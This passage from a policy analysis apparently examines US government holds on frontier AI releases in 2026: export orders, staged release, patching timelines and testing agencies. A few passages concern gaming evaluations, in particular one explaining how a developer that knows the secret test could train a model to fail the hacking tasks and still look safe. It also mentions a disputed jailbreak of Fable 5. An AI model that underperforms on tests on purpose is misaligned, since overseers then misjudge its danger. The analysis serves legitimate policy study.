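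Even if the order was lawful, export control is an odd way to stop a release. It gave Lutnick no authority over American users, who lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that verified every customer's nationality could have kept selling to Americans. The regulations also exempt software that is already widely disseminated, which might include published open weights, so an order might fail to stop an open-weight release.

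### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic didn't sue over the order, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. The Californian company, which makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, filed a complaint in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Its software developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5 overnight, and it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Legion argued that the order exceeded the department's powers under export law, and that another statute protected the models as informational materials.

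Legion asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek a faster, temporary block. The government withdrew the controls a week after the complaint, and Legion then dropped its claims (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). No judge decided whether access to a model is an export, so the department could make the same argument again.

The episode also shows that courts offer little protection against a short hold. Nobody sued for eleven days, and the order ended before the court could decide the case. A developer negotiating with officials for permission to sell its product has another reason to avoid litigation. Anthropic's only comment on Legion's suit was to thank the administration for working to resolve the matter.

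### GPT-5.6

Arthur Rothrock, Legion's chief executive, explained his suit by asking what would stop the government from doing the same to a company like OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. The same week, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the administration wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during this preview.

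The request grew out of conversations with two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. An unnamed source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, quotes the remark and doubts that the model quite matched Mythos. Nobody had published a definition of "Mythos-like", so neither he nor OpenAI could check whether the description fit.

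OpenAI agreed, though Altman said this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. It announced the preview on 26 June and released the model to the public on 9 July. The government did not issue a legal order and had little need to, because OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models after turning down a request.

This was the most orderly of the three interventions. Officials acted before the launch, so no customer lost a tool already in use, and the delay was short. Mowshowitz thinks the first few weeks of such a process do little harm, since developers have other work to do before a full release. He estimated that American models were about nine months ahead of Chinese ones, so delaying every release by two months would reduce the lead to about seven. The delays don't add up across models, because the developer keeps training the next model during each delay. Because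 that work continues, delaying a release does nothing about the risks of models inside the company.

### The interventions compared

| Part of the system | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Anthropic's own warning | Amazon's report, after launch | Talks with OpenAI before launch |
| Test | No published pass mark | Testing before launch, then a disputed jailbreak | No published pass mark |
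| Decision | White House | Commerce Secretary | White House offices |
| Hold | Informal refusal of wider access | Licence requirement, which led to a full shutdown | Customers approved one by one |
| End | No published conditions | Negotiated after 18 days | Public release 13 days after the preview was announced |

The government received a signal each time, but only because a company volunteered it. Amazon could have withheld its report, and Anthropic could have launched Mythos Preview without warning the government. The holds also worked, in that the developers obeyed them.

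The test and the decision were the weakest parts. In July, a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler replied that the Fable order "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the department had relied on its own evaluation of the risks and pointed to CAISI as the body that does such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that no other agencies had reviewed the order, and said the law didn't require them to.

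No one published a finding that might have settled the argument over the jailbreak, so outsiders had to choose between Sacks's description and Anthropic's. People who normally disagree about regulation objected to the outcome. Transformer, which argues that dangerous models probably need government oversight, called it the worst version of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after the release. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes such controls, argued that every model will have vulnerabilities that need patching, and asked whether each new vulnerability would now justify a shutdown. Anthropic similarly argued that if a narrow jailbreak is enough to recall a model, no developer can release anything.

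That last objection is strong against a rule that any jailbreak stops a release, but Lutnick may not have been applying such a rule. He may have thought that Fable's underlying abilities made even a small weakness in its safeguards unacceptable. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four points: how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to turn into an attack, and how easy they are to find. On Anthropic's own evidence, Amazon's method would score very low on the first. If both sides had agreed on such a scale before June, they would at least have had to argue about the same thing.

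The Fable order caused problems beyond lost sales. Businesses that had built the model into their own products had to trace every automated connection to it, and those with foreign staff had to work out who had been using it. Allied governments lost access along with everyone else. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that a presidential memorandum issued a week earlier said no company should be able to cut American forces off from an AI system they depend on. The order then made Anthropic do much the same to American allies. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, took the order as proof that a country relying on foreign technology can be cut off overnight.

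Nobody can tell whether the benefits of these interventions outweighed the drawbacks, because nobody knows what would have happened if Fable 5 had stayed on sale. If criminals didn't misuse it after July, the new classifier may have stopped them, or the original safeguards may have been good enough. The same uncertainty applies to the White House's decision to keep firms out of Glasswing and to the two weeks when most people couldn't use GPT-5.6.

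### Whether the government singled out Anthropic

Many people suspected that the Fable order was a punishment. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. In late August, a federal judge in California found that the label was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A divided appeals panel in Washington has separately let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain, and Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

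The ruling in California concerned a different department and a different decision, so it doesn't prove anything about Lutnick's motives. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 are evidence against the suspicion of hostility, since OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration. But OpenAI got a request before launch and a short preview, while Anthropic got a shutdown with penalties attached. That difference could reflect hostility, or it could be because OpenAI agreed and Anthropic refused. If the government had published a threshold, outsiders could have checked whether both models had crossed it.

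Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the president's June order. That path is officially voluntary, but developers deciding whether to follow it will presumably consider what happened to Fable 5.

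## Running a hold and ending it

The Fable order ended after 18 days, but nobody had said at the start what would end it. An official can avoid this problem by stating a hold's purpose on the first day, because the purpose determines how long the hold should last and how to tell when it has worked.

### What a hold is for

| Purpose | Who does the work | Likely length | Test for ending the hold |
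|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the model's safeguards | The developer | Days or weeks | New testers fail to get past the safeguards after an agreed amount of effort |
| Fix the weaknesses the model could exploit | Software makers and their users | Weeks or months | Users have patched an agreed share of important systems, or a final date arrives |
| Learn more about the model | Testers | As long as the chosen test takes | The result meets a standard set beforehand |

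A hold for repairing safeguards is the easiest to end fairly, because the developer controls the work. When Alder adds a filter to Alder 4, testers should repeat the attack that succeeded and try variations on it. They should also check that the filter still lets harmless requests through.

Patching depends on thousands of organisations that neither Alder nor the agency controls. Some hospitals will never update their software, and it would be unfair to keep Alder 4 off the market until they all had, so this kind of hold needs a final date as well as a target. It also works better for hacking risks than for biological ones, because biological defences take much longer to prepare.

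A hold meant for learning more about a model can drag on, because testers can always think of another test. If they want 100 more attempts on the simulated hospital networks, the agency should say beforehand how many successes would justify keeping the model back. If a hold has several purposes, each needs its own criterion for deciding whether it has been met. Otherwise, officials may impose a hold to protect government networks and end it because the developer has improved a filter.

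### Full hold or staged release

A full hold keeps the model from everyone except the developer and the testers. It makes sense while nobody knows what the model can do. After that, a staged release usually makes better use of the time, because trusted partners can use the model to find weaknesses before attackers do.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, offers the best evidence for this approach. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says its bug-hunting improved rapidly because of more capable models and better techniques for steering them and filtering their results. In *The zero-days are numbered*, the company predicted that defenders could now win "decisively". But Mozilla has a specialist security team and controls its own product. Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quoted by Rosen and O'Brien, warns that a powerful model won't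 by itself make a hospital with a tight budget and a small security team safer. The companies that make hospital software would be better partners than most hospitals.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing followed roughly this logic. Its partners included the Linux Foundation and large technology companies, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026). A repair by any of them protects a great many people, but each extra partner adds a risk of theft or misuse. If each had an independent 0.2 percent chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10 percent with 50 partners and 21 percent with 120. New partners are therefore worth adding only if they can fix something important that existing partners can't.

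The White House order of June 2026 has developers and the government choose partners together. A developer choosing alone might favour its best customers, but a government that uses the model itself has a reason to keep the list short. When the White House opposed adding 70 organisations to Glasswing's first 50, one of its concerns was whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. The objection apparently didn't last, since the Cloud Security Alliance reports that the programme later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

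The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* that, as conditions of access, partners may have to disclose sensitive information and agree to continue working with the government. Published criteria for choosing partners would reduce favouritism. These could include how many people depend on an organisation's software, how quickly the organisation can release fixes and how well it can protect the model.

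Staged release doesn't work for published weights, because one recipient can copy them to everyone else. An open-weight developer could still offer a hosted version to partners first and publish the weights at the end of the hold.

### How much patching fits into a hold

The draft of the American order gave the government up to 90 days of early access, reduced to 30 in the signed version, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The Record reported that industry leaders had pressed for 14 days. Most outside defenders would not yet have access to the model during that time, but the three figures help compare how much patching would fit into holds of different lengths.

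Suppose that users patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 45 days. This rate is an assumption. After *t* days, the share still exposed is

0.5^(*t* / 45)

The last column of the table uses a second assumption, based on real data. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, analysed patching records that the security company Qualys supplied for Verizon's yearly report on data breaches. In 2025, 35 percent of cases were still open 28 days after the American government listed the flaw as one attackers were using, and about 9 percent had no prospect of closing soon. The column assumes that this 9 percent never close and that the rest close at a steady rate that matches the day-28 figure.

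| Length of hold | Still exposed if half are patched every 45 days | Still exposed on a curve fitted to the Qualys data |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 81 percent | 58 percent |
| 30 days | 63 percent | 33 percent |
| 90 days | 25 percent | 11 percent |

The Qualys data probably make patching look faster than it would be during a hold, because they cover flaws that attackers were already exploiting, which organisations treat as urgent. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports less encouraging figures from the same Verizon report. The median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, close to the 45 assumed here and up from 32 a year earlier. But organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the listed flaws, so the median presumably leaves out the ones they never finished. Unfinished patching matters because one unpatched computer may be enough to let an attacker into a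 hospital.

Both columns also assume that a patch exists on the first day. If software makers needed 30 days to write one, holds of 14 and 30 days would end with every system still exposed, and a 90-day hold would end with 40 percent exposed at the assumed rate.

Results from Glasswing suggest that writing patches is a serious bottleneck. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, according to its dashboard (quoted in Openwall, 2026). Five months into the programme, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes, or 0.8 percent of all findings. Only 9.8 percent of findings had reached the software's maintainers. People still have to check that a flaw is real before reporting it.

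These numbers don't prove that Glasswing achieved little, since some of the unpatched flaws may be minor or may not be real. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" about the data and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details that would let others check it. A government that bases the length of a hold on patching needs its own count of how many flaws have been patched. The June order called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery of flaws and the distribution of patches, and that office could keep the count.

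A patch can also help attackers, because comparing the old software with the new reveals the flaw. That used to take scarce expertise, but Anthropic found that AI models can now do much of the work. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that an open-weight model had turned Firefox patches into working attacks before users received the update. Publishing hundreds of patches and then ending the hold a week later could therefore leave users who update slowly worse off. Counting the days from when users can install the patches would be safer.

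### How soon other models catch up

A hold on one model protects people only until someone else releases a similar one. In May 2026, Epoch AI used an index of general ability to estimate that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January. *How far behind are open models?* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so the true gap could be closer to eight months.

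The best evidence on hacking comes from tests by the British AI Security Institute (AISI), described in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On short tasks, the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched models released four and five months before them, respectively. On simulated networks, GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model released seven months before it that hadn't been at the frontier. AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025.

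In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag in hacking ability at 6 to 7 months. But these figures may not apply to an unusually large jump in ability. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict how soon an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), found that Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, performed significantly below the latest frontier models.

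At the assumed patching rate, 16 percent of systems would still be exposed after four months and 4 percent after seven. On the curve fitted to the Qualys data, about 9 percent would be exposed at both points. A hold of more than about six months would do little for patching, because systems still unpatched by then won't be updated and criminals may soon have an equivalent model without safeguards. A 90-day hold is shorter than even the lowest estimate of the lag. It could also lengthen the lag a little, because rivals can't train their models on the outputs of a model they can't use.

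The American framework may miss part of the problem because it reportedly didn't cover open models (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). An agency that can delay only closed models would use up defenders' time with no control over when that time ends.

### Time to adapt

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments should treat the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which they know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She thinks trying to permanently stop a dangerous ability from spreading would fail. The first model with that ability may need a huge computing cluster, but a similar one can often run on a good laptop within a couple of years. Enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive while working less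 and less well. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that even nuclear controls, which cost a great deal, benefited from a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium.

Toner suggests using the buffer to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build new AI defences into widely used software, and plan for recovery from major attacks. She accepts modest delays to release as one way to lengthen the buffer. Better forecasting also lengthens it by letting defenders start earlier. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, likewise see adaptation as a complement to controlling how AI spreads.

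This is a good argument for short holds, but only if they are combined with serious defensive work. Toner also admits that the buffer might be too short, for instance if someone found a method that suddenly made existing models much better at hacking. She doesn't think her argument applies to AI systems that escape human control, since people have little experience of adapting to that.

Others disagree about whether attackers or defenders adapt faster. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, who opposes the open release of dangerous capabilities, replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The patching data support Papadatos's view for organisations like hospitals, though large software companies may adapt much faster.

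Holds also widen the gap between what developers have and what the public has, because developers can keep using a held model themselves. If a developer's best models double in ability every four months, a 30-day hold increases its lead over the public by about 19 percent, and a 90-day hold by 68 percent. During a hold, outside researchers can't study the model, and voters have to rely on the developer's account of what it can do.

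This objection is strongest against long, full holds. Staged release reduces the problem by letting outsiders use the model, especially if independent researchers are among the trusted partners. If a model is dangerous enough to hold back, the agency should also ask whether the developer's own staff need stricter limits on its use.

### Pausing together

A developer under a hold loses customers to rivals that may be about to release something just as dangerous. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed having developers stop together:

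1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. They study the capability and put safety measures in place.
5. Work resumes once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Developers could pause voluntarily, with only public pressure to hold them to it. They could also sign an agreement, hire a common auditor whose findings bind them all, or be required by law to pause. Competition law is an obstacle to the private arrangements because an agreement between competitors to delay their products can look like a cartel, though a statute could remove that problem.

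Coordination would make a hold on Alder 4 much more useful if Alder's closest rival planned a similar release three weeks later. But a false alarm at one company would then halt work at several. The agency would have to define "related work" narrowly and tell other developers enough to recognise the danger without showing them how to reproduce it. Foreign developers that refused to join would still limit how long a pause could help.

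### Deadlines and reasons

American drug regulation is a useful model. A company that wants to test a new drug on people can normally start 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives its application, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. The FDA must briefly explain a hold when imposing it and send written reasons within 30 days. Once the company has answered every point, the agency has 30 days to reply. The hold continues until the FDA lifts it, even if the agency misses that deadline.

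An AI agency should copy drug regulators' duty to give reasons for a hold and to answer a complete response by a fixed date. But unlike a hold on a drug trial, a hold on an AI model becomes less protective as the months pass, because criminals may release the same model. A drug trial also exposes only a limited number of people, who have agreed to take part, and doctors can stop giving them the drug.

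Foreign investment reviews address security risks closer to those of AI. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States has 45 days to review a deal and 45 more to investigate, with a 15-day extension in extraordinary cases. The president then has 15 days to decide, so the whole process takes at most 120 days. The committee can approve a deal with conditions, much as an AI agency could approve a model with extra safeguards.

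Companies that run out of time often withdraw their filing and submit it again, which restarts the clock. AI developers could be similarly pressured to volunteer for a second review, so the law should count the total time a model has waited. The comparison fails in part because the president can order a company to sell a business after a deal has closed, but no official can recall published weights. It also fails because a model can change every few weeks, while a purchase happens once.

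When the time limit expires, the law can end the hold, extend it automatically or require a new finding. Automatic extension gives an agency little reason to hurry. For a hosted model, expiry could instead widen access by one stage, for example from trusted partners to verified businesses, unless the agency produced new evidence. Open-weight releases have no such middle stage, so a renewable hold with a firm maximum would suit them better.

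Whatever the consequence of missing a deadline, it has to take effect automatically. Anthropic's policy sets a 90-day deadline for disclosing flaws that its models find, but VulnCheck found that ten flaws had passed the deadline undisclosed and another 168 would reach it within 30 days. There may have been good reasons to keep some of them secret, but outsiders can't plan around a deadline that passes without effect.

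### Retesting and appeals

A developer that has repaired its model should get a new test quickly, but unlimited attempts would make passing too easy. An unsafe model with a 20 percent chance of passing each independent test by luck has a 49 percent chance of passing at least one of three. The agency should therefore consider all the results together and use some tests that the developer hasn't seen. It should also retest the exact version that the developer plans to release, along with its filters and tools.

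Theo Bearman, also quoted by Rosen and O'Brien, wants the American framework to set clear expectations for how companies act on test findings before releasing a model more widely. Without them, a developer could receive a worrying result on day 29 and still launch on day 31.

Appeals also have to be fast, since a ruling after the hold has ended doesn't help the developer. For a 60-day hold, a panel might have ten days to decide whether the agency had enough evidence for its finding and followed its published standard. The panel wouldn't need to repeat the tests. The hold should normally stay in force during the appeal, because a mistaken release may be impossible to undo.

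Secret evidence makes a hold harder to appeal. In a 2014 case brought by Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, a federal appeals court held that a company facing an order under the foreign-investment rules must be able to see the unclassified evidence against it and respond. An AI developer should have at least the same right, and security-cleared lawyers and technical experts could examine the classified evidence on its behalf. Lawfare warns that when standards are unknown, passing a review may depend as much on good relations with the government as on safety. An appeal can correct that only if the panel has a written standard to apply.

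### What to tell customers and rivals

Customers need notice of a hold because they may have planned products around the new model. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, 2026) warns that even a 30-day review could delay businesses' access to new capabilities. If Alder's customers know the hold will last until at least 1 June, they can keep using the old model or choose another supplier.

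But rivals can also learn from an announcement that a capability is possible, and thieves can learn which company to attack. American drug and investment regulators both keep most of their files confidential. If a hold is completely secret, though, outsiders can't check whether the agency treats similar companies alike, and well-connected customers may hear about it first.

The agency could announce the hold, its general purpose and its expiry date, but withhold the successful attacks and detailed test results. After the hold, it could release more as the information became less dangerous. Software makers already delay disclosure in this way. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after releasing a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. It shortened that period for some of the flaws it found with Mythos Preview because it thought other software makers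 urgently needed to see what the models could do.

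## The agency that tests and decides

Someone has to run the tests, judge the results, and order or end a hold. How well they do it depends largely on who employs them, who pays them, and who can overrule them.

### What the job needs

The agency needs people who can bring out a model's best performance, because a weak tester can make a dangerous model look safe. AI companies want to hire the same people and can pay them more. Testing is also becoming more laborious. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to test AI agents, explains that testers used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. Testers now have to examine every step, because an agent can make a huge mistake along the way and still get the right result.

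Testers also need secure computers, because they handle models with the safeguards off. They need experts in biology and hacking who have security clearances. Developers must trust the agency enough to show it unreleased models, and the agency must be independent enough to give a developer or a politician an unwelcome answer. Trust and independence can conflict, because an agency that gets access only through developers' goodwill has a reason not to upset them.

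If a specialist costs $400,000 a year, including overheads, the American testing centre's budget of $10 million would pay for 25 specialists and no computing time. Divided among 40 models a year, that budget would come to $250,000 per model.

### Four kinds of agency

| Type of body | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Developers can be candid with it because it doesn't punish them | It has little authority and usually little money |
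| Security agency | It already has cleared experts, secure computers and intelligence on attackers | It works in secret and may neglect other harms |
| New regulator | Congress can design its powers and duties for the job | It takes years to build |
| Licensed private evaluators | They can hire quickly and pay well | They may depend on the companies they judge |

Representative Josh Gottheimer, who sponsors the American AI Security Act, favours a security agency. According to MeriTalk, he argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews. His argument is good when tests involve classified knowledge of weapons or of weaknesses in government networks. It is weaker when they check whether a model obeys its instructions or deceives its users, because private groups such as METR and Apollo Research have done much of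 the leading work on such tests.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

A new regulator could cover all of these, but a government that needs to review a model next month can't wait for one to be set up. The most practical arrangement for now is probably a civilian centre that leads the testing, borrows experts with security clearance from the security agencies and hires private evaluators when it has too much work.

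### Whether the testers should also decide

Officials who run the tests understand the evidence best, and they can act without explaining it to another office first. But testers who can block a release will come under pressure from everyone with a stake in it, and developers may share less information with them. If the testers only report what they found, a politician can weigh the drawbacks of blocking the release and answer to voters for the decision.

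Gottheimer's bill partly separates these tasks. The Commerce Department would write the rules, in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. But developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations after its tests, so in practice the NSA would also make many of the decisions.

American aviation separates investigating from deciding more cleanly. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes its findings, but only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an aircraft. The government must reply formally to the board's recommendations within 90 days. An AI agency would need a much faster reply. If the testers found that Alder 4 could break into hospital networks and the Secretary of Commerce wanted to release it anyway, the Secretary could be required to give written reasons before the launch. Separating testing from deciding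 achieves little if the person deciding can quietly ignore or rewrite the test results.

### The American testing centre

CAISI, a standards body that serves as the Commerce Department's testing centre, began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in voluntary agreements to let CAISI test their models. By then, it had completed more than 40 evaluations.

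The centre's position has since weakened. President Trump's June order gave the NSA the leading role in the classified cyber benchmark. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. The centre hired a director in April, but the administration fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in.

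The centre also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed an order of 29 September telling the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). The centre's $10 million budget is not known to have increased with the change. For comparison, Senate appropriators proposed in November to raise the budget of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, by about $77 million.

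The White House has been gaining control of the centre. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A Commerce Department official said Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

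A White House official justified the October plan by saying that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where decisions are made. The Fable 5 episode supports this. The department imposed a shutdown, and its own testers, by Anthropic's account, later praised the safeguards it had found inadequate. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more attention and money.

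Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the administration or the industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has done so, but outsiders would struggle to find out, because the reporting line is informal and the centre no longer publishes its results. The end of publication seems more serious than the change in who the centre reports to, because a centre that reported to the White House but published every finding would be harder to manipulate than a formally independent one that published nothing.

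Congress could give the centre's director a fixed term and allow dismissal only for a good reason. But the Supreme Court has been limiting Congress's power to protect officials this way, so a legal duty to publish may be a more dependable safeguard. Congress could also set the centre's budget for several years at a time, which would make it harder to punish testers for an unpopular result.

### The British institute

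Britain's AISI is the closest foreign equivalent. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's, which implies AISI gets roughly $80 million a year. Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of America's, so Britain spends about 60 times as much relative to its economy. AISI has used the money to hire more than 100 technical staff and build its own simulated networks. It publishes much of what it finds.

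AISI is part of a government department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it isn't independent of politicians. It has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release. Developers work with it by choice, so its advantages over CAISSI are money, staff and openness, not authority. If AISI found Alder 4 too dangerous, it could warn Alder, British ministers and the American government, but Alder could still launch it.

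Even this access may not be secure. One of the unanswered questions Conner lists about the American review framework is whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British testing centre, which is the better funded of the two, could lose early access to American models. If it doesn't, the United States could make more use of British results while its own centre remains small.

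### The unpublished American framework

The White House met its 1 August 2026 deadline for finishing a framework for reviewing models before release. The tests and the thresholds for covered models were classified. The framework itself was unclassified, but the White House declined to publish it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

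There are good reasons to hide some of this. A developer that knows the exact test can train its model to do badly on those tasks, or to refuse them, without making it any less dangerous. If the agency used 50 hacking tasks and Alder got a copy, Alder could train Alder 4 to fail all 50 with almost no loss of general hacking skill, and the model would look safe on the test. Attackers may also learn from detailed tests which weaknesses the government considers most serious.

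Those reasons don't extend to the procedure. Schools keep exam questions secret but publish the syllabus and the pass mark, and an agency could similarly publish:

- the dangers it tests for and how it chooses models
- who decides, under what law and by what date
- what a developer must do after a bad result, and how to appeal

Whether to publish the numerical threshold is a harder question. Publishing it lets a developer aim for a score just below it, but also lets outsiders check whether the agency treats two equally capable models alike. If the test questions stay secret and change often, aiming for such a score is difficult, so the reasons to publish are stronger.

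Secrecy about the procedure also helps large companies. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that officials had previewed it for selected technology companies and had generally left out smaller and open-source developers. A company that knows the rules can schedule its tests and launch around them, while a start-up that hasn't seen them has to guess. The preview undermines the argument that secrecy stops companies from preparing for a review, because the companies best able to prepare saw the rules.

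The other danger is favouritism. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, without outside oversight. Allen writes for Protect Democracy, a non-profit that sued four federal offices on 1 September to obtain the framework. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that often opposes regulation, shares part of the concern. In *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and threatens protected speech.

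The White House replied that parts of the evaluation have to stay secret for national security. A spokesperson added that the government won't necessarily "broadcast them to everyone" just because they are unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

The lawsuit has produced little. In September, the White House science office released 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out, as Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described. On 30 October, the national cyber director's office refused to release any of another 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index of what the government withheld:

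| Records | Pages | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential advice |
| Draft executive order, 24 May, cited as covering the legal authority | 7 | Confidential advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved trusted partners | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, business secrets |

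The government has a reasonable case for withholding the messages, because a list of partners would help thieves choose targets. Its case for withholding the framework is weaker. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, and the framework was supposedly unclassified in August. Officials may have classified it later, or it may contain classified passages. But the government also claims it can't release any part of the seven pages, which is hard to believe of a document that explains a voluntary process.

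No court had ruled on these claims by early November. By early December, there was no sign that the White House had published the framework. Developers that didn't attend the briefings still can't read the rules that may govern their next release.

### Evaluators paid by the companies they judge

Private evaluators could do much of the testing that a small agency can't. But a company that chooses and pays its own evaluator can replace one that reports problems. The Associated Press notes that Anthropic and OpenAI can limit evaluators' access or stop using them. The problem is worse than in ordinary accounting because evaluators have so few customers. Only six companies signed the White House accord, so an evaluator that offends one may lose a sixth of its market.

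The external auditors that the accord requires will have a narrower task. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) explains that they assess whether a company's internal controls and detection systems work. These audits are useful, but they don't test whether a model is too dangerous to release.

Reformers have proposed three main remedies. Under random assignment, an agency would pick the evaluator from an approved list. Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund, and the agency would pay evaluators a fixed fee whatever they found. Under licensing, evaluators would need government approval and could lose it for poor work, as the FRONTIER Act proposes.

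The best evidence for the first two comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. Some factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Others were randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely than those the factories chose to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

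The experiment combined these changes, so it can't show how much each contributed. Measuring smoke is also easier than measuring what an AI model can do, and far more people can do it. If only three firms in the country can test Alder 4 for hacking and one of them has just worked for Alder, only two are left for random assignment.

Repeat tests would probably help in either case. If the agency randomly retested a fifth of models and an evaluator hid dangerous results for three, there would be a 49 percent chance that at least one of the three was retested. This only works if the government's testers are good enough to find what the evaluator hid. Licensing also requires skilled government testers, because an agency can't revoke a licence for poor work that it can't recognise. Private evaluators can therefore add to a government testing centre but can't replace it.

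### Lessons from drug and aircraft regulators

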